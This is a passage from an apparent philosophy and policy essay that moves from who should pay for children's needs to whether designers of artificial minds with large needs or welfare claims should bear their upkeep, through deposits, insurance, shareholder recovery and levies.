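Children also grow up and work, which may give people without children a reason to help pay for them. In *Rights, Equality and Procreation* (1995), Casal and Andrew Williams argued that, on a view like Dworkin's, justice need not require people to subsidise parents even when the children make those people better off, though it may require a tax on having children when they threaten to leave others worse off. They returned to the subject in a chapter of *Dworkin and his critics*.

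Ordinary dealings between neighbours support this. A man who paints his house beautifully cannot charge his neighbours for it, even if their houses rise in value, but they can charge him for the damage if he spills paint on their gardens.

The main difficulty with the tax is its effect on the children. A parent who has 10 units for three people can pay it only by giving her family less, so the children pay for a harm they did not choose to cause. The tax would be easier to defend if it fell only on well-off parents, but then the childless would still have to bear the cost of poorer people's children.

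Serena Olsaretti, in *Children as Public Goods?* (2013), gave a reason why the comparison with the painted house may fail. The neighbours simply enjoy something that happens to be next door, whereas the law deliberately shares out the benefits of raising children. A modern state taxes the earnings of grown-up children and spends the money on pensions and services for everybody, including people who never had children. Olsaretti argued that it is unfair to share the benefits this way and leave parents with the costs.

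Suppose each child, once grown, pays 6 units into a pension fund that the original ten share equally. The fund receives 12 units and pays each of them 1.2. If the parent raised the children alone, she spent 6.67 units on them and gets back the same 1.2 as people who spent nothing. The nine others receive 10.8 units between them. On these figures, the benefit would justify asking them for the 8 units needed to guarantee the minimum, but not the 15 they would lose under equal sharing.

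Rakowski had rejected an argument of this kind. He thought it unjust to charge people for benefits they had not asked for, and expected most of the benefits to go to the child's own family. Anderson replied that families might receive most of the benefits among isolated hunter-gatherers, but that in a modern economy people mostly consume what strangers produce, and anyone who intends to go on living after the next generation starts work will want its labour. She added that parents and other unpaid carers already do work that benefits everyone else.

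The strongest objection to Olsaretti's argument is that it makes a child's support depend on what the child will later contribute. Philip, the young man in the Cornwall case, had severe disabilities and was unlikely ever to pay much tax. The argument would give taxpayers no reason to help his parents, although he needed far more help than most children. Governments could also avoid the obligation by no longer sharing the benefits. If each child's pension contributions went only to that child's parents, people without children would owe nothing under this argument.

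### Charging the children later

In *Should Kids Pay Their Own Way?* (2015), Patrick Tomlin considered a third possible payer, the child, who would contribute after growing up. He argued that because all adults have benefited from being raised, it is fair to ask them to contribute to the cost of raising children. On this view, the nine people without children in the example could not say that the two newcomers had nothing to do with them, because somebody once paid to raise the nine as well.

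This argument avoids a problem with Olsaretti's, because the contribution does not depend on whether today's children will be useful. It also answers Rakowski's complaint that the childless pay for other people's choices, since they would be paying for something they have already had.

One objection is that children never agree to be raised and cannot refuse, and people do not normally owe money for things that others gave them without asking. A defender could compare the child to an unconscious man whom an ambulance crew treats and later bills. Charging him a reasonable price seems fair, because he needed the treatment and could not be asked.

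The comparison with the ambulance crew works for taxpayers who helped to raise a child they had no part in creating, but not for parents. The crew did not knock the man down, whereas parents brought about the child's need, so meeting it looks more like fulfilling a duty than doing the child a favour. Tomlin's argument therefore better explains why adults should pay taxes towards other people's children than why they should pay their own parents back.

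### Who pays for a need that nobody blames on the child

None of these philosophers holds children responsible for needing food and care. Rakowski gives the child a claim against its parents, and Casal and Williams consider a tax on parents. Anderson and Olsaretti would spread at least some of the cost. Even Tomlin asks adults to pay because they received something valuable, not because they were at fault for needing it. So the argument that began with Louis bears only on who should pay, not on how much a child should have.

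That question is easy when the parents can afford the cost, since most people would agree that they should pay much of it. It is harder when they cannot or will not pay. Under Germany's system of advance maintenance payments, the child's support does not depend on who pays in the end. A society can hold parents responsible and still guarantee the child a minimum, as long as somebody else covers the shortfall. In the example, each of the nine others would pay 0.89 units, and of the views described here, only Rakowski's would let them refuse.

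## Artificial minds designed with large needs or claims

Parents decide whether to have a child but have little say in how much the child will need. Someone who makes an artificial mind might decide both. A designed mind is one whose maker chose its needs or its capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly life can go for the mind itself. The maker might choose how much computing power the mind requires, what it enjoys, and how much each extra pound improves its life. Nobody has yet shown that such a mind exists.

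### Three kinds of large claim

A designed mind could be expensive to keep, like a person who needs nursing day and night. Another could cost little to keep but gain far more welfare than a human does from the same money. A designer could also make thousands of minds that each need little but whose claims together exceed those of the people around them.

Suppose a public fund has £10,000 a month and supports ten people. Each needs £1,000, which gives them one unit of welfare, and half that amount gives them half a unit. A designer then adds one or more artificial minds, and each mind's need is the amount that gives it one unit. The fund could send each pound wherever it adds the most welfare, pay every claimant the same proportion of their need, or pay everyone the same amount. The table shows how much of the £10,000 would go to the designed minds under each rule.

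| Designed minds | Most welfare in total | Same proportion of need | Same amount each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mind that needs £9,000 | nothing | £4,737 | £909 |
| One mind that gains 1,000 times as much from each pound | £10,000 | £1 | £909 |
| 1,000 minds that need £10 each | £10,000 | £5,000 | £9,901 |

If the fund divides its money to maximise total welfare, the expensive mind gets nothing, because the money does more good for the people. If the fund divides its money by need, that mind takes nearly half, and each person's share drops from £1,000 to £526. The mind that gains 1,000 times as much gets everything under the first rule and almost nothing under the second. With equal payments everyone gets £9.90, which is almost enough for one of the cheap minds and useless to a person. The cheap minds do well under all three rules. A designer who wanted as much of the fund as possible would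 therefore find out how it divided its money before deciding what to build.

### From the utility monster to digital minds

The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a mind with large claims in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His "utility monster" gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Utilitarians think the right action is the one that produces the most total welfare, so they seem required to sacrifice everyone to the monster. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism.

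Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argued that computers could make something like the utility monster real. They called it a super-beneficiary, a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources", and listed nine ways digital minds could surpass humans.

One source of large needs or claims is speed. Computer chips run millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so a digital mind with enough hardware might think thousands of times faster than a person. At 1,000 times human speed, it would live through 1,000 years of experience in one calendar year. Running faster costs more, so such a mind would not necessarily gain more from each pound than a slower one. But it could keep buying extra life long after a rich human had run out of useful things to buy.

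A designer could also make artificial minds that feel more pleasure than people do, by leaving out the limits on human enjoyment. People enjoy food less as they get full, and boredom dulls most other rewards. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may also have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal matters as much.

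Preferences are a less promising source of large claims. A designer could make a mind whose only wish was that at least fourteen stars should exist, but it would already be satisfied and have no reason to ask for money. Making a mind with extremely strong wishes is harder, because there is no agreed way to compare the strength of different beings' wishes. In the standard theory, economists represent an agent's preferences with a utility function *u*, and replacing it with *au* + *b*, where *a* is any positive number, doesn't change the agent's choices. Multiplying the numbers by a million therefore gives nobody else a reason to care more about the result.

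Shulman and Bostrom also included the ease of copying software. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that this confuses one being who outweighs humans with many beings who together do so. The objection is right about the definition, and the difference matters morally. Someone could deny that any single being's pleasure justifies taking food from ten people and still think a thousand beings with ordinary needs should count for more than ten.

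Shulman and Bostrom wrote that a simple utilitarian would conclude that people should hand over all their resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once humans are no longer useful. They instead preferred a compromise in which super-beneficiaries might get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Even that share could leave people very well off if digital minds made the world many thousands of times richer. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that the hard part would be keeping this compromise in place once the minds outnumbered the people.

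People who reject utilitarianism could still face a similar problem. If digital minds had the same right as humans to a basic income, their owners or the minds themselves could make copies until the money ran out. Paying everyone the same would push the income below what a human needs to live. Dividing the money according to how much good it did would be no better for humans, since the amount that kept one person alive for a day might keep a digital mind going for a year. To prevent this, a government would have to favour humans or restrict copying. Shulman and Bostrom thought that restrictions could be fair, because societies would surely limit births if people could produce a baby every few minutes.

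### What 67 experts expected

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad warned that they had probably recruited too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

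The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to assume that the first would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Participants estimated what share of all digital minds' welfare, ten years later, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The most common answer was 0%. The median was 7.5% and the mean was 23.1%, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

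Some participants doubted that anyone could build such a mind within ten years. Others thought that welfare might not grow in step with computing power, or that "1,000 times a human's welfare" might be meaningless. They also saw little commercial reason to make one, since smaller, simpler systems would be cheaper and easier to manage. But some pointed out that a few such minds would be enough to account for nearly all the welfare in existence.

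The survey question was about how much welfare one mind could have, not how much it would gain from each pound. A mind with 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare that also cost 1,000 times as much to run would count in the survey, but it would not be a super-beneficiary in Shulman and Bostrom's sense. The answers are therefore weak evidence against a mind that gains far more welfare than a human from each pound. They are no evidence against large numbers of ordinary digital minds, which participants expected. The participants' median estimate was that digital minds would match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind.

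### Counting minds that can split

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimated that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the plausible range covers several orders of magnitude. Shiller counted systems with visible traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious.

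The total bill also depends on what counts as one mind. If a single model on one group of chips acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people, Shiller counts a hundred minds, one for each relationship, while someone counting models would count one. With equal payments per mind, the first count would make the bill a hundred times larger.

Shiller also scored how "minded" a system is, giving it one to three points for each of five traits and squaring the total. A system with 7 points gets 22% of the maximum score and one with 10 points gets 44%. Shiller did not propose basing support payments on this score. If a government did so, a designer could double a 7-point system's claim by raising three traits by one grade each, perhaps without affecting its welfare.

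Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, imagined a mind that could divide and merge at will. On 1 November it splits into a million beings, each of which claims unemployment benefit. On 2 November they all vote, and on 3 November they merge again, having collected a million payments and elected their candidate. Splitting would also defeat a means test. A being with £1 million in savings could split into a hundred beings with £10,000 each, all under Universal Credit's £16,000 limit, without giving anything away to another person.

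### What makers owe

Schwitzgebel and Garza argued that an artificial mind with the same psychological and social characteristics as a human would deserve similar moral consideration. They thought its maker would owe it more than people owe to human strangers, because the maker caused it to exist and probably also chose features that affect whether its life goes well, such as how happy it is by default. They compared the relationship to that of a parent and child or, where the maker controls the mind's whole world, a god and its creature. People who buy a mind and switch it on, or adopt one from somebody else, would take on similar duties.

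One objection is that the mind should be grateful for whatever it gets. Suppose a man pays $1,000 to build a robot with a human-like mind and $10 a month to maintain it. After two years, he would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. He tells the robot that it owes him its existence, and that he would never have built it if he had known he would have to keep paying forever.

Schwitzgebel and Garza replied with the story of Ana and Vijay, who have a son and give him eight happy years. The parents then decide they would rather buy a boat, and since nobody else can easily take him, they kill him painlessly. They too would never have had the child if they had expected to pay until he was 18, but almost nobody would accept this as an excuse.

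The reply works well for a robot that expects to go on living, as their human-like minds would. A duty to keep paying might lead people to make fewer minds, which anyone who thinks it good to create happy beings could regret. But a duty to support children might also lead people to have fewer of them, and the objection does not help Ana and Vijay. The argument is less clear for simpler minds, although Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, later suggested that makers of artificial life might have duties to it like those of an owner to a pet.

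### Present systems and the law

Researchers disagree about whether any present system has welfare, though few think the case is strong. Shiller thinks current systems could matter morally only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, wrote in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. He added that Anthropic calls the moral status of its own model, Claude, "deeply uncertain".

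If the uncertainty lasts, people might sacrifice real human interests for systems that have no interests worth the sacrifice, or do terrible wrongs to systems that deserve better, as Schwitzgebel (2023) pointed out in *The Full Rights Dilemma*.

No law of 2025 or 2026 appears to give an AI system a claim to support, and some American states have moved to rule such claims out. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had passed laws against AI personhood by 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with an act that excludes artificial intelligence from the word "person" in the state's code, according to the bill-tracking website FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House passed such a bill by 94 votes to 2, but it got no further, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). In Kentucky, a Democratic representative announced a similar bill in September (James, *Proposed Kentucky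 law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further than Tennessee's act by declaring AI systems "nonsentient", according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. It would also bar them from owning property and make their owners or developers responsible for harm they cause. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, chairs the committee considering it. In November 2026 he said that none of the committee's AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*.

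Tennessee's act would stop an AI system from claiming a benefit that state law gives to "persons". A later legislature could still pay for the care of minds that are not persons, much as governments already protect animals. Companies usually count as persons in law, so a firm could still ask for public money to look after the minds it had made. Rost objects that none of these state laws or bills has an expiry date or requires lawmakers to review it as the science develops.

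### Who would gain

Designers have good reason to make artificial minds cheap to run while they pay the running costs themselves, as the survey participants expected. They have less reason to do so once somebody else pays. No published study appears to examine owners who collect support on a mind's behalf, so the figures below are invented.

Suppose a government recognises that some artificial companions have welfare and pays £40 a month for the upkeep of each one. A firm that can run a companion for £10 makes £30 a month on each, or £30 million on a million of them, besides whatever its customers pay. If the government instead covers the firm's costs and adds 10%, the firm makes £1 a month on a companion that costs £10 to run and £10 on one that costs £100, so it would gain by designing companions that need more.

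Money meant for the companions might all stay with the firm, which runs the computers they depend on, sets the price and decides what they receive. If the companions could take their funding to another provider, competition would reduce the firm's profit on each one, though the firm could still gain by making more of them.

A dishonest firm could fake needs instead of creating real ones. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagined a robot with no feelings that shrieks and pleads when its battery runs low. Such a robot might convince officials as well as customers. They recommended designing machines so that people's reactions match what the machines are. New York adopted a narrow version of this idea in October 2026, to protect children rather than public money. Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots there may not lead users under 18 to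 believe that the chatbots are alive or feel human emotions.

A group could also gain from minds it didn't own, if they shared its aims. Suppose two communities of 100 people each receive half of a fund that pays everyone equally. If one community makes 800 minds that hold its beliefs, its share rises to 90%. If the minds can vote, the community could also win every election. Shulman and Bostrom foresaw this voting problem and suggested that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies.

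Some designers might not want anything for themselves. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey thought utilitarians might deliberately create minds with an enormous capacity for welfare, because they believe a world with more welfare is better. Such designers might be sincere and have no money to support the minds they made.

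## Could designers be made to bear the costs of the minds they make?

A firm that made a million needy companions, kept the profit and left the public to pay for their upkeep would be in much the same position as the neighbour in Cumbria who gave £60,000 to a son. In both cases, someone would keep money that could have met a need, and taxpayers would meet the need instead. No published proposal appears to apply deprivation or look-back rules to the makers of artificial minds, so the application below is a new one, based on the British and American rules. A few writers have suggested other ways for makers to pay.

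### Bonds, promises and a robot called Moxie

The nearest published idea comes from Shulman and Bostrom, in their thought experiment about people who could have a baby every few minutes. They suggested that births could be limited by making parents "post a bond adequate to meet the needs of offspring" before creating them, or by rationing permits. They thought similar rules might suit digital minds that can copy themselves, but did not say who would hold the bond, how large it should be or what would happen if the needs grew. In their comparison the copying mind is the parent, but a firm that makes minds could post a bond more easily than a copying mind could.

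Bostrom and Shulman returned to the subject three years later in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). They argued that a universal safety net would need limits on the reproduction of AI systems almost at once, because AI systems can be copied quickly. They also wanted rules to stop firms creating minds that would have bad lives, since firms may lack the sympathy parents have for their children. They said creators have a duty to consider the welfare of the minds they make, which is a weaker duty than paying for it, and they thought it too early to call for government regulation.

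Other proposals rely on AI companies to volunteer. Kokotajlo (2024) suggested that a company set up a team with its own budget for AI systems that might be conscious or might object to their work. If a system's objection held up after investigation, the team could let the system go on existing on a small server with no internet connection. The team would refuse requests that cost too much. The *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* would have a company sign contracts to pay people the AI systems trust, who would promise to spend the money as the systems asked. Those people could sue the company if it did not pay, but they might be unable to collect if it went bankrupt. Their promise to the systems would have no legal force.

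One maker, Embodied Inc., has already run out of money and shut down. It sold Moxie, a robot about a foot tall that befriended children and depended on the company's servers. After the shutdown, videos of children sobbing over the loss spread. For *I don't Want You to Die* (2025), Yang, Ma and colleagues showed 72 Americans four minutes of these videos and asked who was responsible and whether the service should have to continue. Participants named the company most often, though some also named parents, developers, marketers or the government. Nearly as many supported continuing the service as opposed it. Supporters suggested government guarantees or robots that could work without the company's servers. Opponents said that businesses fail and that children can become too dependent on a robot.

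The group was small and had just watched an upsetting video, and they were worried about the children, not the robot. Nobody has shown that Moxie had needs of its own. But the practical difficulty would be the same for a designed mind that did, because the company that owed the service no longer had any money. Embodied offered software called OpenMoxie to replace the servers, but Yang and colleagues say it came at the last minute and was too technical for most families.

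Most proposals about AI liability concern the harm AI does to people. Tech Policy Press's *Building an AI Superfund* comes closer to covering a mind's upkeep, because it would make AI companies help pay for public problems they knowingly cause. It is modeled on a Vermont law that charges fossil fuel companies for climate damage. A legislature could add the cost of abandoned minds to such a charge, but the proposal does not include it.

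### Why the mind should not be the one to pay

The simplest way to copy the benefit rule would be to treat the mind as having notional capital, meaning the money its designer should have set aside. If a mind needed £500 a year for 20 years, its notional capital would be £10,000. Officials would reduce this by £500 for each year they withheld support, so the mind would go without upkeep for all 20 years. A Medicaid-style penalty period would have the same effect.

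The woman who gave her brother £25,000 at least made the gift, and could ask for it back. The mind never had the money and did not decide how much it would need. Sponsor deeming already puts some immigrants in a similar position by counting income they never receive.

Withholding support would also put no pressure on the designer unless the designer cared about the mind or customers complained. Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that threatening to punish minds built to sacrifice themselves willingly for a cause would achieve nothing, so governments might have to sanction the minds' creators instead.

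The liability therefore has to fall on the designer. Section 72 of the Welsh Act already covers cases where the person who gave assets away is not the person in need. But officials cannot withhold support from a designer that has not asked for any, so they would need a debt they could enforce in court. They could also refuse the designer permission to make more minds until it paid. Meanwhile, someone would have to keep the existing minds running, much as an English council must keep providing care while it argues with another council about who should pay.

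### What the designer did

The act that matters in deprivation law is getting rid of an asset. For a designer, the closest match is taking money out of the firm. A company that pays its owners £4 million and then cannot afford the upkeep of its minds closely resembles a widower who gives away his savings and then cannot afford a care home.

If only giving money away counted, though, a firm could escape by never having enough. Suppose a firm with £2 million makes minds that will need £10 million, spends everything on building and advertising them, and fails. It has given nothing away, and under the British rules the man who lost his savings speculating on the stock market kept his benefit for a similar reason.

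The act that triggers liability could instead be creating the mind. The designer would then owe the mind's upkeep because it created the need, whatever it later did with its money. Child maintenance works this way, since officials do not ask whether a father wanted the child or could afford one. The main liability would therefore come from outside deprivation law, which would add a second stage, extending the debt to people who took money out of the firm.

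### Purpose or date?

A British-style purpose test would excuse nearly every designer. Firms will make companions to sell them, and need not be aiming to get public money for their upkeep. A firm may well foresee that the public will end up paying, but a benefit tribunal does not treat foresight as proof of intent. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected companies to make most digital minds, but disagreed about whether they would do so deliberately or as a by-product of other work. A firm that makes a mind without knowing it cannot be doing so to get public support.

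It also seems harsh to charge a firm for 20 years' upkeep of a mind that it made as a by-product and that nobody knew existed, just as it seems harsh to penalise Agnes for her gifts. The English care test suggests a possible exception, because councils ask what the person could reasonably have expected. Under a similar rule, a firm would owe upkeep only if it could reasonably have expected its system to have needs that matter. But researchers disagree so much about which systems have welfare that any firm could claim to have been surprised, and firms that avoided looking into the question would have the best excuse.

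A rule based on dates would help here more than one based on motives. Tech Policy Press expects fossil fuel companies to argue that Vermont is punishing them for conduct that was legal at the time and denying them due process. AI firms would say the same if they were charged for minds they made before there was any law on upkeep. A legislature could answer most of this objection by announcing the rule first and charging only for minds made afterwards. It would still have to decide what to do about the earlier ones.

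Medicaid's five-year window serves a different purpose. It spares officials from having to prove why someone made a gift, and it would also spare them from having to prove why a firm paid its shareholders. But a firm could wait until the five years had passed, because it can choose when to stop paying for its minds, whereas most people can't choose when an event such as a stroke will put them in a nursing home.

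### £10 million of upkeep

Suppose a designer makes 1,000 minds, each of which needs £500 a year for 20 years. Their upkeep comes to £500,000 a year and £10 million in all, ignoring interest and inflation. The designer pays £1.5 million for the first three years, then distributes £4 million to its shareholders and dissolves. Nobody has agreed to pay the remaining £8.5 million.

Under a rule like section 70 of the Care Act, the shareholders would owe the shortfall, but no more than they had received. Officials could recover £4 million if they found every shareholder and all of them paid, which would leave £4.5 million unpaid.

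Now suppose that officials can recover only money that left the firm in the five years before the public began to pay. The £4 million left at the end of the third year, so they could still recover it. But a well-advised firm with the same £5.5 million would pay its shareholders £2.5 million on the day it made the minds, keep £3 million for six years' upkeep, and then dissolve. The payment would be six years old by then, so the shareholders would keep it, and £7 million of upkeep would remain.

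A window that ran back to the creation of the minds would be weaker still. A firm could pay £2.5 million over five years, stop the day after, and owe nothing towards the other £7.5 million.

| Rule | Firm pays | Shareholders return | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £1.5m | nothing | £8.5m |
| Shareholders return what they received | £1.5m | £4m | £4.5m |
| Five-year window on payments to shareholders, firm plans ahead | £3m | nothing | £7m |
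| Five-year window from creation, firm plans ahead | £2.5m | nothing | £7.5m |
| £10m deposit at creation | £10m | nothing | nothing |

Only the deposit covers the whole cost. At £10,000 per mind, a firm with £5.5 million could afford it for only 550 of 1,000 minds. The deposit leaves nothing unpaid partly because the other 450 would never exist.

### How the debt would shrink

Notional capital falls as officials withhold support, while a designer's debt would fall as the designer paid for the minds' upkeep. The debt would start at £10,000 for each mind and fall to £8,500 after three years. It would not fall merely because time had passed or the public had paid instead.

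The designer would owe the mind's upkeep, so the debt should change with the cost. It would shrink if cheaper computers cut the cost to £300 a year, and grow if the mind turned out to need £700. The mind's own earnings could count towards its upkeep. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that firms may keep making digital minds until the minds' wages only just cover their running costs. A mind in that position would cover its own upkeep until a newer model took its work, and then it would need help.

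They also expect commercial pressure to delete obsolete minds and give their hardware to better ones. A debt that ended with the mind would add to this pressure, since the designer in the example could save £8,500 per mind by deleting them all after three years. One safeguard would be to make the debt survive deletion, with the designer paying the £8,500 into a fund for abandoned minds, so that deleting them saved nothing.

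A stronger safeguard would be a ban on deletion. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) predicts that if AI persons come to exist, a right to continued existence will become fundamental for them, as the right to life is for humans. The right could include protection from permanent deletion, which governments could override only for something as serious as human safety, though the paper calls the content of such a right speculative. If the right lasted as long as the mind did, the designer might have to pay indefinitely.

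Pausing a mind is much cheaper than running it. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing enough information about today's most advanced AI systems to revive them later, and suggest spending about 0.1% of the budget on this. For a mind that costs £500 a year to run, that would be 50p a year. If a stored mind loses nothing that matters, a designer could meet almost the whole debt by switching the mind off and keeping the file, but if 17 years of not existing is a serious loss, storage would only postpone the debt. Lawmakers writing rules on upkeep would have to decide which view to follow, because running the mind would cost a thousand times as much as storing it.

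### Shareholders and buyers

Shareholders normally risk only what they invested. Asking them to return a distribution is consistent with that, since they give back only money that came out of the firm. But shares change hands, and someone who sells the day before a distribution gets a price that includes it, while the buyer who paid that price has to return the distribution. And if 50,000 people shared the £4 million equally, each would owe £80, which might cost more than that to collect. Recovery would work best against a parent company or a few large owners.

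Two American bills show how legislators might reach such owners. Ohio's House Bill 469 protects parent companies and key stakeholders unless the person suing can show misconduct, such as a subsidiary being "intentionally undercapitalized to evade financial responsibility for damages". The Ohio Legislature's analysis of the bill gives another example, using a corporate structure to hide or deflect liability. According to the Missouri House of Representatives, a similar bill there would let courts hold parent companies liable for significant harm on the same grounds. Both bills concern harm that AI systems cause. A legislature that wanted to cover upkeep could extend the undercapitalization ground to firms that deliberately kept too little money for the minds they made.

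It would be harder to make buyers bear the costs. Bostrom and Shulman count whoever starts a copy as one of its creators, which could include a customer who switches on a companion. But a customer who paid the full price did not receive a gift, so a rule like section 70 would not apply. The price may have been low because the firm left out the cost of 20 years of upkeep, but most customers could not have known that.

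Buyers could take on the cost openly, as sponsors of immigrants do when they sign an affidavit of support. A customer might agree to pay £500 a year for as long as they kept the companion, and the designer would remain liable if the customer stopped paying. Parents who buy a companion for a child would know what they were promising. Without such an agreement, a customer could face a large bill if the firm disappeared, much as Moxie's owners lost the robots they had paid for.

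### Paying in advance

A deposit does not require anyone to prove motives, check dates or find the shareholders. American coal companies must post a bond for restoring the land before they begin surface mining, because they may have little money left once the coal is gone. For a designed mind, a human trustee or a public body would need to hold the money, at least in places that follow Ohio's proposal to stop AI systems from owning property.

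The deposit could be smaller than £10 million if it earned interest. At 3% a year above inflation, about £7.4 million would provide £500,000 a year for 20 years. A permanent right to upkeep would require about £16.7 million, a little over twice as much. These sums would be enough only if the designer had estimated the need correctly, and a designer that wanted a small deposit would have a reason to estimate low.

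A smaller requirement would be to keep three years' upkeep on deposit at all times, which is £1.5 million in the example. If the firm failed, the minds could run for three more years while a trustee looked for someone to take them over. That gives less protection, but small firms might be able to afford it.

Insurance would tie up less money. If a designer has a one in ten chance of failing after three years, the average loss is a tenth of £8.5 million, or £850,000, and an insurer would charge somewhat more. The insurer would also check designers' accounts, so officials would not have to, and charge more to those more likely to fail. Nobody appears to have published a scheme for insuring upkeep.

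Insurers don't usually pay for losses that the customer causes on purpose, so if a firm emptied its own bank account, its minds might have no cover. The law could require the insurer to pay for the minds' upkeep first and then try to recover the money from the firm's owners, just as British motor insurers must often pay the victims of drivers who broke the terms of their policy. A slump in the industry could also bankrupt many designers at once, and perhaps their insurers too.

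### A need is not a gift

One objection to borrowing from deprivation law is that nobody gives anything away by making a mind. If a man gives away £50,000, a council can compare his bank balance before and after. A designed mind never existed without its need, so it is unclear what the designer's choice should be compared with.

Suppose the designer could have made companions that did the same job for £200 a year each, but chose a design that needs £500 a year. Over 20 years, that choice costs £10 million more than making no minds and £6 million more than using the cheaper design. Deprivation law provides no way to decide which comparison is right, and officials could argue for years about what the cheaper mind would have been like.

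The reply is that the cheaper design matters only if the designer owes nothing for ordinary needs. Under a rule that makes the designer responsible for creating the mind, the designer owes the full £10 million, whatever another design would have cost. Parents pay maintenance on the same principle, since officials don't work out what a less expensive child would have needed. This reply is convincing, but accepting it means accepting that making a needy mind is more like having a child than like giving away savings. A designer could still argue, as Olsaretti does for parents, that the public should share the cost if it shares the benefits of the minds' work.

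### Proving what a firm wanted

A firm's purpose can be hard to identify because its engineers, accountants and directors may want different things. A group of companies could also divide the work, so that one designed the minds, another sold them and a third, with no money, ran them.

Firms also keep records that families don't. If a board approved a £4 million distribution two weeks after its accountants had forecast £8.5 million of unpaid upkeep, the minutes and the forecast would be better evidence of purpose than the blood pressure readings were in Sheffield. Proving intent against a firm would therefore be easier than it is for a council to prove it against the family of a widower with dementia.

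If creating the mind were the act that triggered liability, nobody would need to prove the designer's intent. For shareholders, a legislature could avoid the question of intent with a rule of priority that barred a firm from distributing money until it had set aside enough for the mind's upkeep. Shareholders would have to return any money they received in breach of the rule, whatever the directors had intended. The legislature would then have to specify how much a firm must set aside.

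### Copies, changes and servers abroad

A laboratory might publish a model, a second firm might alter it, and a customer might start a thousand copies. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted a model law on harm from AI that addresses part of this problem. It treats the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the AI model. Developers, distributors and deployers can share liability according to what each contributed.

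Applied to upkeep, the idea would charge each party for the needs it chose to create. Suppose a laboratory releases a model whose copies each need £500 a year, and another firm alters it so that they need £2,000. The second firm would owe the extra £1,500. It is less clear who should owe the first £500, because the laboratory designed the need but whoever started the copies decided how many there would be, and Bostrom and Shulman count both as creators. Charging whoever starts a copy seems better for ordinary needs, since only they can keep the number down. The laboratory could then have to pay if they did not, which would give it a reason to sell only to customers who could afford the upkeep. It could not choose its customers, though, if it published the model for anyone to download.

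Under the Institute's wording, a laboratory would usually remain liable after a customer had modified its model, because it can foresee that customers will do so. That rule is reasonable for a dangerous product, but it would be harsh if applied to the cost of upkeep and a stranger could multiply the laboratory's debt by starting a million copies.

Another difficulty, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists among its open questions, is how to add up the interests of thousands of nearly identical copies. The cost of upkeep does not depend on the answer, because a thousand running copies use a thousand times as much computing power as one, whether they are one mind or a thousand. How much someone owes can therefore be worked out from the electricity bill.

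Some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey mentioned that firms might make digital minds in outsourced locations, at sea or in space. A designer abroad would be hard to bill, but a mind on a foreign server has no claim on British taxpayers unless someone brings it to Britain or the British government decides to support it abroad. The government could charge whoever brought it in, just as it could charge whoever started a copy.

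### Minds that nobody would make

A deposit would also prevent some good lives. Suppose a companion would enjoy its life, need £500 a year and earn £400. A designer that had to cover the £100 difference would not create it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, on many views that value creating good lives, failing to fill the future with minds that could live extraordinarily well would be an enormous loss.

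Shulman and Bostrom discuss the view that nobody has a duty to create anyone, which the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up as "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, a companion that never existed has lost nothing, so the deposit does it no harm. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject the strict version, partly because it gives no reason to protect future generations from climate change. Anyone who rejects it has to accept that something of value is lost when making designers pay prevents a companion from being created.

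A better answer is that the public can still choose to pay. If people think such companions would have lives worth subsidising, a government can offer £100 a year for each one, up to a set number. Taxpayers, rather than designers, would then decide how many minds to support before anyone made them. The two-child limit barely changed how many children poorer women had. But firms compare costs and income more carefully than most couples do, so a charge would probably have a much larger effect on the number of minds made.

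The cost would also fall on firms with foreign rivals. Bostrom and Shulman warn that companies and countries with high ethical standards should not burden themselves so heavily that they fall behind, and prefer rules that many countries adopt together. If Britain alone required £10,000 for each mind, British firms would make fewer of them, and some would move abroad.

### When the designer has no money

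A maker held liable can pay only what it has. Embodied had no money left for its servers, so finding it at fault could not have kept them running. If there is no deposit or insurance, other people have to decide whether to cover the shortfall.

One possibility is to charge the rest of the industry. If ten designers had each made 1,000 minds and one failed with £4.5 million unpaid, a levy of £500,000 on each of the other nine would cover it. For each firm, that equals one year's upkeep. Careful firms could reasonably object to paying for a careless one, but they would also have a reason to press for proper deposits, to avoid paying for the next failure.

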